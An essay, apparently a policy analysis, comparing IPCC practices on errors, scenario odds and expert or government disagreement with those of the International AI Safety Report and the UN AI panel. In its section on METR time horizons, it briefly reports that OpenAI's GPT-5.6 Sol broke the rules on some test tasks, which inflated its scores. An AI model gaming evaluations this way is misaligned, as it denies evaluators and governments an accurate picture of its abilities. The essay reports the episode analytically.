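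A slip may also have contributed. A 1996 study projected that the world's glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350, and the Asia chapter gave the same areas with the year 2035. A comment on Skeptical Science describes the date as an apparent typing error.

Reviewers had noticed problems before publication. The Japanese government asked what level of likelihood "very high" meant, since the IPCC has fixed terms for this. An expert doubted that the claim held for the Karakoram mountains, where research suggested that some large glaciers were growing. Another reviewer pointed out that glaciers could not both disappear by 2035 and still cover 100,000 square kilometres that year. Nobody seems to have asked where the date came from. The authors kept it, and the chapter's Review Editors did not stop them.

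The claim about Himalayan glaciers stood for almost three years. In November 2009 a paper published by India's environment ministry disputed that climate change was causing the glaciers to retreat abnormally, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it. RealClimate's *The IPCC is not infallible (shock!)* (2010) credits a December blog post in which the climatologist John Nielsen-Gammon examined the claim's origins. In January *New Scientist* reported that the claim's date came from its own interview, and the IPCC began a review (Vaughan 2010, *UN climate scientists review Himalayan glaciers claim*).

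On 20 January 2010, the IPCC's leaders expressed regret that the paragraph relied on "poorly substantiated estimates" and that the IPCC's standards of evidence had not been properly applied (IPCC 2010). They defended the Synthesis Report's broader conclusion that the loss of mountain ice would speed up and reduce water supplies. They did not give a corrected date or rate of retreat, so an official who had relied on the 2035 date learned that it was wrong but not what to use instead.

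The IPCC already required its authors to check the quality of their sources, and a magazine interview quoted in a charity's report would have failed any serious check. Peer review did not catch the error because reviewers mostly comment on a draft's claims and have little time to trace its references. The authors also repeated part of the paragraph, including the false date, in the volume's Technical Summary.

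Government review offers little protection against such errors. The same volume gave the share of the Netherlands below sea level as 55%, when the correct figure is 26%. The Dutch government had supplied the wrong figure.

### Which reform addresses which error

In its 2010 review, the InterAcademy Council criticised the IPCC's slow response to reports of errors. It recommended that Review Editors use their authority to make authors answer reviewers' comments, and that the IPCC apply its rules on unpublished sources more strictly. The IPCC revised its procedures in response, and they now state that newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information.

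In May 2011 the IPCC also adopted a procedure for correcting errors. Someone who suspects a mistake can report it, and the working group's leaders have it examined with the authors' help. If they confirm the mistake, the IPCC publishes a correction. The procedure would probably have shortened the Himalayan episode, because the people who doubted the date would have had somewhere to send their evidence and the IPCC would have had to investigate it.

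The same procedure could not have corrected the sea-level range, because it applies only to mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information available when they wrote. New findings have to wait for the next report. The 2007 report labelled its table accurately and explained what the table excluded, so there was no error to report, although many readers drew the wrong conclusion from it.

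More research helped with sea level, as did a better way to display what the authors could not agree on, the Sixth Report's dashed curve. Formal expert elicitation, which the InterAcademy Council also recommended according to RealClimate (2013), can supply a number when models cannot. Neither the curve nor elicitation would have prevented the Himalayan error. A separate place for severe but uncertain outcomes could make such errors more common, because authors may accept weaker evidence for a claim when they do not have to call it likely. The sources behind a severe case need at least as much checking as those behind the central estimate.

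AI panels face both problems more often than the IPCC because they work faster and rely more on company reports and papers that have not been peer-reviewed. A panel could assign one person to trace every number in its summary back to the original measurement, to reduce the risk of repeating a false claim. It could also print what a range leaves out in the same table row, to reduce the risk of a misleading omission. The 2007 sea-level table would have needed one more column, with "0.1 to 0.2 m or more" beside each range.

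## Should a scenario carry a probability?

The IPCC gives a separate range of warming or sea-level rise for each emissions scenario, but it has mostly declined to say how probable the scenarios are. The 2026 International AI Safety Report did the same with four scenarios for AI in 2030. In climate research, omitting the odds left users to supply their own, and many of them came to treat an extreme pathway called RCP8.5 as business as usual.

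### The dispute of 2000 and 2001

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions to 2100. A team under the energy economist Nebojša Nakićenović built them from four storylines about population, economic growth and technology, and assumed governments took no steps to limit warming. The team wrote that there was "no single most likely, 'central,' or 'best-guess' scenario". A year later, in its Third Report, the IPCC used the scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100. Officials could not tell how likely 5.8°C was.

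Stephen Schneider warned in the IPCC's first guidance on uncertainty that readers will assign their own probabilities if experts give none. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), he applied this warning to the scenarios and argued that governments cannot decide how hard to fight warming until someone assesses how likely it is.

Arnulf Grübler and Nakićenović replied in *Nature* that July. They argued that scientists can estimate a physical probability by repeating an experiment and counting the results, but nobody can repeat the twenty-first century. Human choices also depend on one another. A society with very low birth rates is unlikely to have high infant mortality, so an analyst cannot choose a value for each variable separately and then combine the values. They feared that experts' guesses would hide the uncertainty behind numbers that looked scientific.

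The lack of repeated experiments doesn't rule out a probability, since the IPCC uses expert knowledge to judge the likelihood of events that nobody can rerun, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. Experts can also give odds for a whole, consistent scenario, although the links between choices are a good reason not to combine variables at random. A stronger objection is that emissions depend partly on the people who read the report. A minister who learns that high emissions have a 30% chance may treat them as outside the government's control, when the minister's own decisions could change the figure.

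Within weeks, the climate scientists Wigley and Raper did what Schneider had predicted. In *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, they noted that the IPCC had given no odds, then assumed that 35 of its scenarios were equally likely. They combined these with 25 values of climate sensitivity and five values each for the carbon cycle, air pollution and ocean mixing, which took 109,375 runs of a simple climate model. They put the chance of warming above 5.8°C at 0.6% and gave a 90% range of 1.7 to 4.9°C. They also had to treat the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity as a 90% interval, because it still had no probability attached.

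These odds were useful, but Wigley and Raper said that the equal weights needed further study. They noted that some high-emission scenarios implied severe ozone pollution, which governments would probably act against for reasons other than climate. Equal weighting also gives more weight to storylines for which the IPCC's team happened to write more variants.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

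For the Fifth Report, climate researchers prepared four new pathways and named each after its radiative forcing in 2100. RCP8.5 was the highest, at 8.5 watts per square metre. Its designers assumed a large population, slow technical progress, no climate policy and a roughly fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. They took it from roughly the 90th percentile of the published no-policy scenarios.

The other three pathways assumed some limit on emissions, so many researchers and journalists took RCP8.5 to be what would happen without one. They called it "business as usual", the name the IPCC had given its own highest path in 1990. The climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* in 2020. RCP8.5 leads to almost 5°C of warming by 2100, but they estimated that the policies then in place would lead to about 3°C. Some estimates of recoverable coal were smaller than the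 amount the pathway burns. Hausfather and Peters asked researchers to label RCP8.5 an unlikely worst case when they used it, and sorted the newer scenarios into "highly unlikely", "unlikely" and "likely".

Roger Pielke Jr and Justin Ritchie complained more broadly in 2021 that researchers often compared damage under RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 and credited the difference to climate policy. But separate modelling teams had built the two pathways on different assumptions about population and the economy. A study that starts from an improbable baseline will also exaggerate what a policy achieves.

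Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 in 2020, finding that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the pathway and that it was the best match of the four pathways up to mid-century. Warming roughly follows total emissions, so this matters for planning to 2050. Hausfather and Peters replied that two errors had cancelled out, since the pathway had too much carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and too little from land use. Even a true match to 2050 would be weak support for the pathway after that date, when most of its extra coal is burned.

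The better defence is that an extreme pathway is useful however unlikely it is. Strong forcing makes the effects of warming easier to distinguish from natural variation, and planners can use the pathway for stress tests, as they can use the hot models. Soils might also release more carbon than expected as the world warms, so concentrations could end up high even if emissions do not. None of these reasons conflicts with the label that Hausfather and Peters wanted.

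In 2021 the IPCC attached no likelihood to its scenarios in general, but one chapter stated that the likelihood of emissions as high as RCP8.5 or its successor, SSP5-8.5, was low because of developments in the energy sector. The IPCC's Seventh Report will draw on the next generation of climate models. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the scenarios for those models, judged the emissions of SSP5-8.5 implausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emission trends, and set the top of the new range lower. By then, modellers had spent more than a decade producing studies of the old range.

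### Four futures for AI in 2030

The OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four scenarios for AI, using information up to October 2025. The 2026 AI Safety Report (Bengio and colleagues) reprinted them in shortened form. The last column gives the length of software tasks that the best systems would complete in half of attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take to do them.

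| Scenario | What AI systems can do in 2030 | Software task length, mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Short, clearly scoped tasks, with detailed prompting and review by people; they still make things up and lose track of long tasks | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Tasks that take a person hours or days; useful as assistants that operate a computer; research-level structured reasoning in mathematics and science | 2 days |
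| Progress continues | Many professional tasks on a computer that take a person about a month, with only high-level direction; some learning on the job | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Nearly all professional work on a computer, at or above human level, towards broad goals that the systems can revise | Over 1 month |

Hobbs and colleagues based the last column on one trend, starting with a system that could do 137-minute tasks and assuming that task length doubles every seven months. The first scenario allows one more doubling. In the second, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, in the third the pace stays constant, and in the fourth each doubling comes 10% faster. They call the 10% "relatively arbitrary". With 30% instead, the fourth scenario would arrive in 2027, and with 3% in 2034.

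The units are easy to misread because Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes, which makes a "day" 24 hours of work. Their "2 days" is about 48 hours, more than a normal working week, and their "24 days" is about 580 hours, more than three months of full-time work.

Hobbs and colleagues call all four scenarios "plausible", a word that is not on the IPCC's likelihood scale. They mean that the evidence is too weak to discount any of the scenarios, and they say they assign no probabilities because of this uncertainty. A scenario with a one-in-fifty chance and one with an even chance could both be plausible in this sense.

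Bengio and colleagues did have some information about the odds. They interviewed nine experts, whose expectations for 2030 matched the second and third scenarios, although all nine thought a wide range of outcomes possible. Bengio and colleagues left this out and wrote that there was "little expert consensus" on which path was most likely. That may be true, but an official who read only that statement would not know that the experts had leaned towards the middle scenarios. The lean is weak evidence, though, because one of the nine was Bengio and six others were senior advisers to the Safety Report.

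### What AI has already overtaken

The first scenario went out of date almost at once. Hobbs and colleagues, publishing in February 2026, projected that AI would complete four-hour software tasks in 2030. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by mid-January Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 already had a 50% success rate on tasks of about five hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the bottom of the interval exceeded four hours. Part of the reason is that Hobbs and colleagues extrapolated from 137 minutes, although they credit OpenAI's GPT-5 with tasks of 217 minutes in the same annex.

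The mathematics in that scenario is also out of date. The scenario describes AI systems managing "some university level mathematics" in 2030. About a quarter of the FrontierMath problems are at research level, and the best score on the set reached 88% in 2026. Even if every failure was among the research-level problems, the system solved about half of them. This result also meets the second scenario's description of mathematical reasoning, four years early.

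Whether AI has passed the second scenario in software depends on how evaluators score cheating. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which broke the rules on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, its time horizon was 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures, 71 hours if METR left them out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The first figure is well below the scenario's 48 hours, and the other two are above it. METR considered none of them robust. Only five of its 228 test tasks took people 16 hours or more, so it had few tasks long enough to measure systems this capable.

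Other researchers have examined how reliable the measure is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend with more allowance for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Dividing Opus 4.6's 12 hours by 2.3 gives 5.2 hours, which still exceeds the first scenario's figure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the past growth came from this easier range, which is a reason to doubt that the trend will hold for longer tasks.

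AI has not yet matched the third scenario, but it may do so well before 2030. From 12 hours in February 2026, AI's time horizon would reach 580 hours in the first half of 2029 if it doubled every seven months, or around the end of 2027 if it doubled every four. METR's latest tests show that this projection could fail on tasks where success takes judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential trend continues for some abilities, but that models remain weaker on such tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

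The fourth scenario projects both a pace of progress and an end point, and only the pace may have been reached so far. METR also assessed how much AI accelerates research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the findings: capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the gain. On the OECD's accelerating curve, the pace rises by less than a quarter in the first year and takes about three years to double. The comparison is rough because METR used a different measure of progress. The evidence is also hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what the assessors found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October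 2026* (2026).

None of this rules out a plateau. Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then stop advancing. But its capabilities would then be far above the plateau they describe, and a ministry that planned for "progress stalls" as written would be planning for systems weaker than those its staff can already use.

### How equal display changes a decision

An official who sees four futures presented equally may give each a 25% chance, much as Wigley and Raper openly gave 35 scenarios equal probability. The psychologists Craig Fox and Robert Clemen reported in 2005 that people assigning probabilities lean towards an even split across the categories listed, so their answers change when a category is divided in two. The Safety Report's executive summary combines a slowdown and a plateau, so an even split would give acceleration a one-in-three chance. Its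 chapter on capabilities lists four possibilities, which would lower that to one in four. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups five scenarios under three rates of progress, so an even split would depend on whether readers counted the scenarios or the rates.

Suppose a government could spend €1.8 billion on a body that tests AI systems and responds to incidents. The faster AI advances, the more harm the body would prevent. The sums and the second set of odds in this table are illustrative.

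| Scenario | Harm prevented (€ billion) | Equal odds | Expected benefit | Illustrative odds | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 0 | 25% | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| Slows | 1 | 25% | 0.25 | 15% | 0.15 |
| Continues | 2 | 25% | 0.50 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Accelerates | 3 | 25% | 0.75 | 35% | 1.05 |
| Total | | 100% | 1.50 | 100% | 2.10 |

With equal odds, the government expects to save €1.5 billion, which is less than the plan costs, so it rejects the plan. With the other odds, it expects to save €2.1 billion and goes ahead, even though the scenarios and the harms are the same.

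Defenders of scenarios without odds would say that the government is misusing them. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* calls scenarios a tool for finding a course of action that holds up under a range of conditions, and stresses that they are not predictions. One such use is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the alternative. Funding the body would waste €1.8 billion if progress stalls, while declining would miss a net gain of €1.2 billion if progress accelerates, so by this rule the government should decline.

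But that answer depends entirely on the stalled scenario, and AI has already advanced beyond it. Without that scenario, the worst regret from funding the body is €0.8 billion, which occurs if progress slows, and the government should fund it. The rule needs no probabilities, but it gives an obsolete scenario as much influence as one that is still possible. Authors who don't assign probabilities still have to decide which scenarios to include and remove those that become obsolete.

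### Between odds and silence

A panel that cannot defend a number such as 35% can still rank its scenarios. Hausfather and Peters did this for emissions with three verbal labels, and Hobbs and colleagues could have done it by putting their experts' expectations beside the scenarios. A ranking would stop readers from assuming the scenarios are equally likely, but it would not settle the decision about the testing body, because "continues" could be the most probable scenario at 30% or at 70%. Wide ranges, such as 30–50%, would give the government more information while still reflecting how little the experts know.

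Conditional odds are a better answer to Grübler and Nakićenović. The IPCC already gives them for warming and leaves the choice of emissions path to governments. An AI panel could give the chance that systems will complete month-long projects by 2030 if computing power for training keeps growing fivefold a year, and a second figure for slower growth. Experts would then judge only how AI capabilities respond to computing power, and ministers could see what limiting or subsidising computing power might change. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study of such odds, in which skilled forecasters gave a higher chance of a sudden speed-up if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. However, most readers want to know what will happen, and they would have to judge for themselves how likely the conditions are.

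The third option is to publish signposts, observations that would count against a scenario or rule it out. Bengio and colleagues advise governments to monitor real-world tests, the rate of algorithmic innovation and the appearance of new kinds of ability, but they do not tie any of these to a particular scenario. Hobbs and colleagues could have done so by stating that they would drop "progress stalls" if a measured horizon exceeded four hours, a condition that was met before publication. For RCP8.5, a signpost might have been a decade in which coal use grew more slowly than the pathway required.

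Signposts suit AI better than climate because the observations arrive within months. They also avoid the dispute over what a probability of human choices means, since anyone can check whether a measurement has passed a threshold. But a panel has to state the scoring rule along with the threshold. If the panel had announced that it would drop the "progress slows" scenario once a model reached a 48-hour time horizon, GPT-5.6 Sol would have met the test under two of METR's three counting methods and failed it under the third. Signposts for the fourth scenario would need figures on how fast companies' own research is moving, and Anthropic's redactions show that a panel may not be free to publish them.

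## What happens when the experts or the governments disagree?

The IPCC requires its authors to record valid scientific views that do not fit the consensus, and it lets governments negotiate every sentence of the summary for policymakers. Some scientists have left in protest, and governments have ended some disputes by cutting the contested material. The two AI bodies do not let governments negotiate the text, but they have published fewer rules for reporting disagreement among their own experts.

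### The IPCC's rules on differing views

Under Principle 10 of the IPCC's governing principles, governments must do their best to reach consensus when they approve a report. If they fail, those who disagree explain why and can ask the IPCC to record their view. Scientific objections belong in the scientific document, and objections about policy or procedure belong in the minutes of the meeting.

The IPCC's procedures (2013) set stricter duties for authors. Lead authors must record views that are scientifically or technically valid but "cannot be reconciled with a consensus view". Review Editors must make sure that the text reflects genuine controversies and that an annex describes any significant scientific differences that remain. Skea (2025), the IPCC's chair, repeated the authors' duties in a presentation in Athens.

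The weak point is the word "valid", because the authors who hold the majority view decide whether a minority view deserves a place. A Review Editor can press them, but they keep responsibility for the text. They can also reduce a dispute to an agreement rating such as "medium agreement", which shows that some experts differ but not how many or why.

The IPCC has a clearer procedure for disputes about errors. If the authors and reviewers still disagree about a correction after an independent committee has examined it, the IPCC publishes a "Contested Erratum", which describes the claimed error and explains that the dispute cannot be resolved until the IPCC next assesses the subject.

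### Two scientists who withdrew

Christopher Landsea, a hurricane researcher at a US government agency, was due to contribute to the Fourth Assessment Report. Kevin Trenberth was the lead author responsible for the text on hurricanes. In October 2004, after a destructive hurricane season, Trenberth joined a press conference with about 40 reporters. Trenberth writes in *Kevin Trenberth On Developments Related To Landsea* that the organisers wanted to correct the impression that hurricanes had nothing to do with global warming.

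Landsea resigned in January 2005 with an open letter, which Iberica 2000's *IPCC hurricane specialist resigns* reprints. He wrote that Trenberth's statements had "subverted and compromised" the process, because a lead author should approach the evidence neutrally. Trenberth replied that several of the letter's charges were incorrect.

Both had some evidence on their side. American Scientist's *Storm Watch* describes theoretical reasons to expect stronger hurricanes in a warmer world and a 2004 modelling study suggesting that winds might increase by about 5% over 80 years. But the historical record showed no obvious trend. Ten experts later produced a milder assessment than the Fourth Report's hurricane findings, which gives Landsea only weak support because he was one of them.

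The economist Richard Tol was a coordinating lead author of an economics chapter in the Fifth Report's volume on impacts, which put him on the team drafting the volume's Summary for Policymakers. In an essay excerpted in *Stavins and Tol on IPCC WG3* (Curry, 2014), he recalls leaving that team in September 2013. The press took notice only around the time of the approval meeting the following spring, when he told Reuters that the drafts had become "too alarmist" and acknowledged that other authors strongly disagreed with him (Doyle, 2014, *UN Author Says Draft Climate Report Alarmist*).

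Part of the dispute was about economic losses. The approved summary put the yearly cost of about 2°C of further warming at 0.2 to 2% of global income, but said losses were more likely than not to exceed this range because the estimates left out many harms. Carbon Brief's *Calculating damages* (2014) argued against Tol by pointing to such omissions, which the IPCC itself had given as reasons to expect higher costs.

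Tol's dissent was narrower than the headlines implied. Skeptical Science's *IPCC issue official rebuttal to more David Rose/Daily Mail nonsense* reprints an IPCC statement saying that he had taken an active part in approving the summary and had agreed with the final wording of every statement related to his chapter.

Neither case shows that the IPCC suppressed a valid finding. But both scientists argued through the press, where readers saw accusations of bias and little of the evidence. Officials would have learned more from a signed paragraph in the report, with a reply from the other authors. That would not have addressed Landsea's complaint, though, because he objected to a colleague's public conduct, not to a draft.

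### Line-by-line approval

Governments can change the text more directly. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes the approval meetings, which usually last a week. Delegates go through the draft sentence by sentence, and the authors answer their requests for changes.

If a few delegations object to a sentence, they meet the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the room or in a corridor. If many object, the chair sets up a "contact group" with one co-chair from a richer country and one from a developing country. The sentence stands once no other delegation asks to speak. If the objections continue, governments can record the disagreement in a footnote or the minutes, or agree to delete the sentence. Delegates rarely want the summary to name their country, so they generally prefer the minutes, which few people read.

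Governments can't easily impose wording on IPCC authors, because the panel would face severe criticism if it changed the text without the authors' consent. The philosopher John Broome, a lead author of the Fifth Report, recalls that delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from its synthesis summary. The authors threatened to resign, and the two sides reached agreement the next day.

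Most changes from government review do not remove material. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, found that summaries in recent assessments grew by 17 to 53% during government review and approval. They shrank only when the subject was highly politically sensitive and governments failed to reach consensus. De Pryck found that most government comments make the text clearer.

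A small group of countries dominates the discussion, according to De Pryck. *Politics of Approval* says that governments often receive the final draft only a day, or even an hour, before the meeting opens, which must make it harder for small delegations to prepare. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that weakened the Sixth Report's synthesis summary in 2023. Outsiders know this because the IPCC admits one news service, the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, to the sessions.

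### What governments cut in 2014

The best-known deletions came in April 2014, when governments met in Berlin to approve the Fifth Report's summary on mitigation. They removed a graph from the authors' draft that divided the world's emissions among four groups of countries by income and showed emissions growing rapidly in upper-middle-income countries such as China.

The UN climate convention of 1992 split countries into a richer group with stronger duties and everyone else. In 2014 governments were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and a graph that grouped countries by income could have suggested a different way to share the effort. David Victor and two colleagues who had worked on the IPCC's mitigation volume protested in *Science* that diplomats had removed useful facts. Navroz Dubash and two other IPCC authors answered in the same journal that grouping countries is itself a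 political choice. They had a point, because the same emissions can make a country look responsible or not, depending on whether one counts totals, emissions per person or emissions since 1850.

Robert Stavins, an economist at Harvard, helped lead the IPCC chapter on international cooperation. He wrote afterwards that governments would not approve any text that made one of them uncomfortable, so they deleted almost three-quarters of the chapter's section of the summary. The deleted text included a passage on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked. Some authors complained that the result was a summary by policymakers instead of a summary for them.

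The figures remained in the chapters, whose wording governments do not negotiate, but readers of the summary could not tell that anything was missing.

In defense of approval, Chris Field and Vicente Barros, who led the Fifth Report's impacts volume, wrote that the sessions with governments "generate broadly shared ownership of scientific knowledge on climate change". Governments are expected not to dispute a statement in climate negotiations once they have approved it. Campaigners have also used the summaries as evidence in court.

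Approving a report makes it awkward for a government to contradict the science later, but a government that doesn't mind the awkwardness can still do so. In 2018 the United States joined in approving the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, but had the minutes record that this did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Two months later, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report at that year's climate conference. In January 2026 it announced its withdrawal from the IPCC.

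### How author groups reach agreement

An assessment can lose information before any government sees the draft. *Discerning Experts* (2019), by Michael Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes, Dale Jamieson and colleagues, examines how this happens, using past assessments of acid rain, the ozone layer and the West Antarctic ice sheet. It finds that assessment authors feel a strong need to present a single view. Many fear that officials will mistake open disagreement for ignorance and use it as a reason to delay action.

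A group under pressure to agree tends to publish whatever all its members can accept. In *Scientific American*, Oreskes, Oppenheimer and Jamieson gave the example of a quantity that most experts place between 1 and 10, while a few think it could reach 100. Everyone accepts that 1 to 10 is possible, so this becomes the consensus range and the higher values are left out. Readers will assume that the group rejected the minority's evidence, even though it did not.

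This explains an underestimate only when the disputed values are high. If a few experts expected much less harm than the rest, the same habit would remove the low estimates. The book also shares several authors with the papers on West Antarctica and scientific caution, so it develops their explanation of the 2007 sea-level range more than it independently confirms it.

### Expert elicitation

In expert elicitation, each expert gives probabilities separately and the organisers publish the combined spread, so the experts do not have to agree on a single statement. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* because computer models still could not represent some of the ways ice sheets lose ice.

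The organisers brought together 22 ice-sheet specialists in two workshops, one in the United States and one in Britain. They first tested the experts with questions from their own field that the organisers could already answer. For each question, an expert gave three numbers, the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The expert thought there was a 5% chance that the true value was below the first, an even chance that it was below the second, and a 5% chance that it was above the third.

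These answers show how well experts judge their own uncertainty. If someone answers 20 such questions, about 18 of the true values should lie between that person's lowest and highest numbers. An expert whose ranges contain only ten is overconfident and gets little or no weight. Among experts who do well on this test, those with narrower ranges get more weight, because anyone can capture every true value by giving ranges too wide to be useful.

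For two levels of warming and several dates, the experts then gave the same three numbers for how much ice Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica would lose or gain through snowfall, melting and flow into the sea. The team combined the answers using the weights and allowed for links between processes, since a cause that speeds up ice loss in one place may do so elsewhere. Allowing for these links raised the estimates by about 15%. The team then added the expected sea-level rise from warmer water and mountain glaciers.

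| Warming by 2100 | Ice sheets, median | Ice sheets, 95th percentile | Total sea-level rise, median | Total sea-level rise, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm | 69 cm | 126 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm | 111 cm | 238 cm |

For a city that must plan for 5°C of warming, the last column gives the experts' combined judgement: a one-in-twenty chance of a rise of more than 2.38 m. The Fifth Report's likely range ended at 0.98 m and did not cover such a rise. The IPCC later used this study as one of the sources for the dashed curve in the Sixth Report.

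Suppose eight experts put the chance of a disaster at 2% and two put it at 40%. All ten can agree only that the chance is at least 2%, which leaves out the two higher estimates. A plain average includes them and comes to 9.6%. If the two experts with higher estimates did worse on the test questions and each got half the weight of the others, the average would be 6.2%. A panel could publish this weighted average beside the ten separate estimates, so that readers could see the split.

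The method has weaknesses. Someone who knows how much ice Greenland lost last year may still predict conditions in 2100 poorly, and no test can check this in time. Experts also read the same papers, so one influential mistake can shift all their answers. An average can hide disagreement, as in the example, where nobody believed the 6.2% figure. An AI panel could set test questions about the next six months and weight its members' views on 2030 by the results, though this would not help with an unprecedented catastrophe.

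### The rules of the AI bodies

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which sets out principles and procedures for the first International AI Safety Report, gives the chair the final decision on scope, writers and wording. The chair must try to reach consensus with the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments. Members who still disagree with a near-final draft may have their views noted in a footnote or appendix.

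This arrangement prevents deletions like those of 2014, because no nominee can block a sentence and a nominee who is overruled can still explain the objection to readers. But it covers only the advisory panel, not the writers. Its procedures also applied only to the first two publications, the interim report of 2024 and the full edition of January 2025. The government called for a review before any later ones. Nominees do not have to record their dissent, so the absence of a dissenting footnote would not prove that they all agreed.

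The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* more often describes disagreement without attributing it to anyone. The UK government's page for the interim edition, for example, notes that experts have different views on the risk of humanity losing control over AI. A reader cannot tell from this whether the experts split evenly or a few disagreed with the rest.

The UN panel began with no procedure. The General Assembly's resolution did not set out how the panel should make rules, and Oweke explains in the Council on Foreign Relations article that governments could not agree on detailed principles. The panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs must both write and apply the rules, whereas in the IPCC all member states decide such matters.

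The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its mandate as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreements. Yet its first report presents a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full, so readers cannot tell which points any member rejected.

Within days of the report's publication, Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that 40 experts from different fields and regions were bound to disagree, and that the panel smoothed over their disagreements. They ask the panel to publish its threshold for consensus and how it treats minority positions, and to present competing views with the evidence for each. They also want records of its deliberations and an explanation of why it put frontier AI and catastrophic risk first, priorities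 that match the research of some prominent members.

The criticism of the missing method is fair. A panel with three months to write could not have run an IPCC-style review, but it could have listed the points on which its members disagreed. The complaint about priorities is harder to judge, because a panel of 40 may have prioritized catastrophic risk because of the evidence or because of who its members were, and outsiders cannot tell which without an account of the discussion.

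Removing governments from the process does not remove politics from the wording either. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares the panel's definition of AI with those of the OECD and the EU, and finds that successive versions make the people who design the systems less visible. De Pryck reports that the IPCC's summaries also tend to avoid naming responsible actors or sectors. In both cases, the reason may be that large groups agree most easily on wording that blames nobody.

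| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who settles the wording | Authors for the chapters; governments and authors together for the summary | The chair | The 40 members |
| How an expert can dissent | Authors must record valid minority views, if necessary in an annex | Nominees could add a footnote or appendix to the first two publications | No published procedure as of July 2026 |
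| How a government can dissent | Footnote or minutes | Only through its nominee | No role in the text |

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) had suggested a compromise in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. A council of 40 member states could attach dissenting footnotes to the yearly report and change its wording, but each change would need a two-thirds majority. A single government could not have removed a graph, because it would have needed 26 others to agree, but a large bloc could have. The Assembly instead gave governments no say over the text.

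### Governments and donors outside the room

A government can also refuse to take part. The United States attended the Bletchley summit but is not among the 29 countries that nominated experts to the 2026 AI Safety Report. *TIME* reported that the United States had declined to back that edition, and the US government does not appear to have published a reason.

The Associated Press reported that the General Assembly appointed the members of the UN panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. The panel had not yet written anything, so this was an objection to the institution. The same objection may explain the absence of the United States from the AI Safety Report, though that is a guess.

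Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the UN panel in a personal capacity, so the panel still has American expertise. The lack of official US support may matter more. According to the panel's figures, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. A report that the US government has rejected may have the least influence in the country where companies build most of the leading systems.

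Critics also question the panel's independence from donors and from the technology companies that employ four of its members. The report lists its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which Tucker and colleagues describe as rooted in technology wealth. They note that the panel gave no amounts or conditions for this funding and published no declarations of members' interests, but they stress that this is not evidence of capture. Dignum also had an interest, which the article discloses, because she was a member of the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

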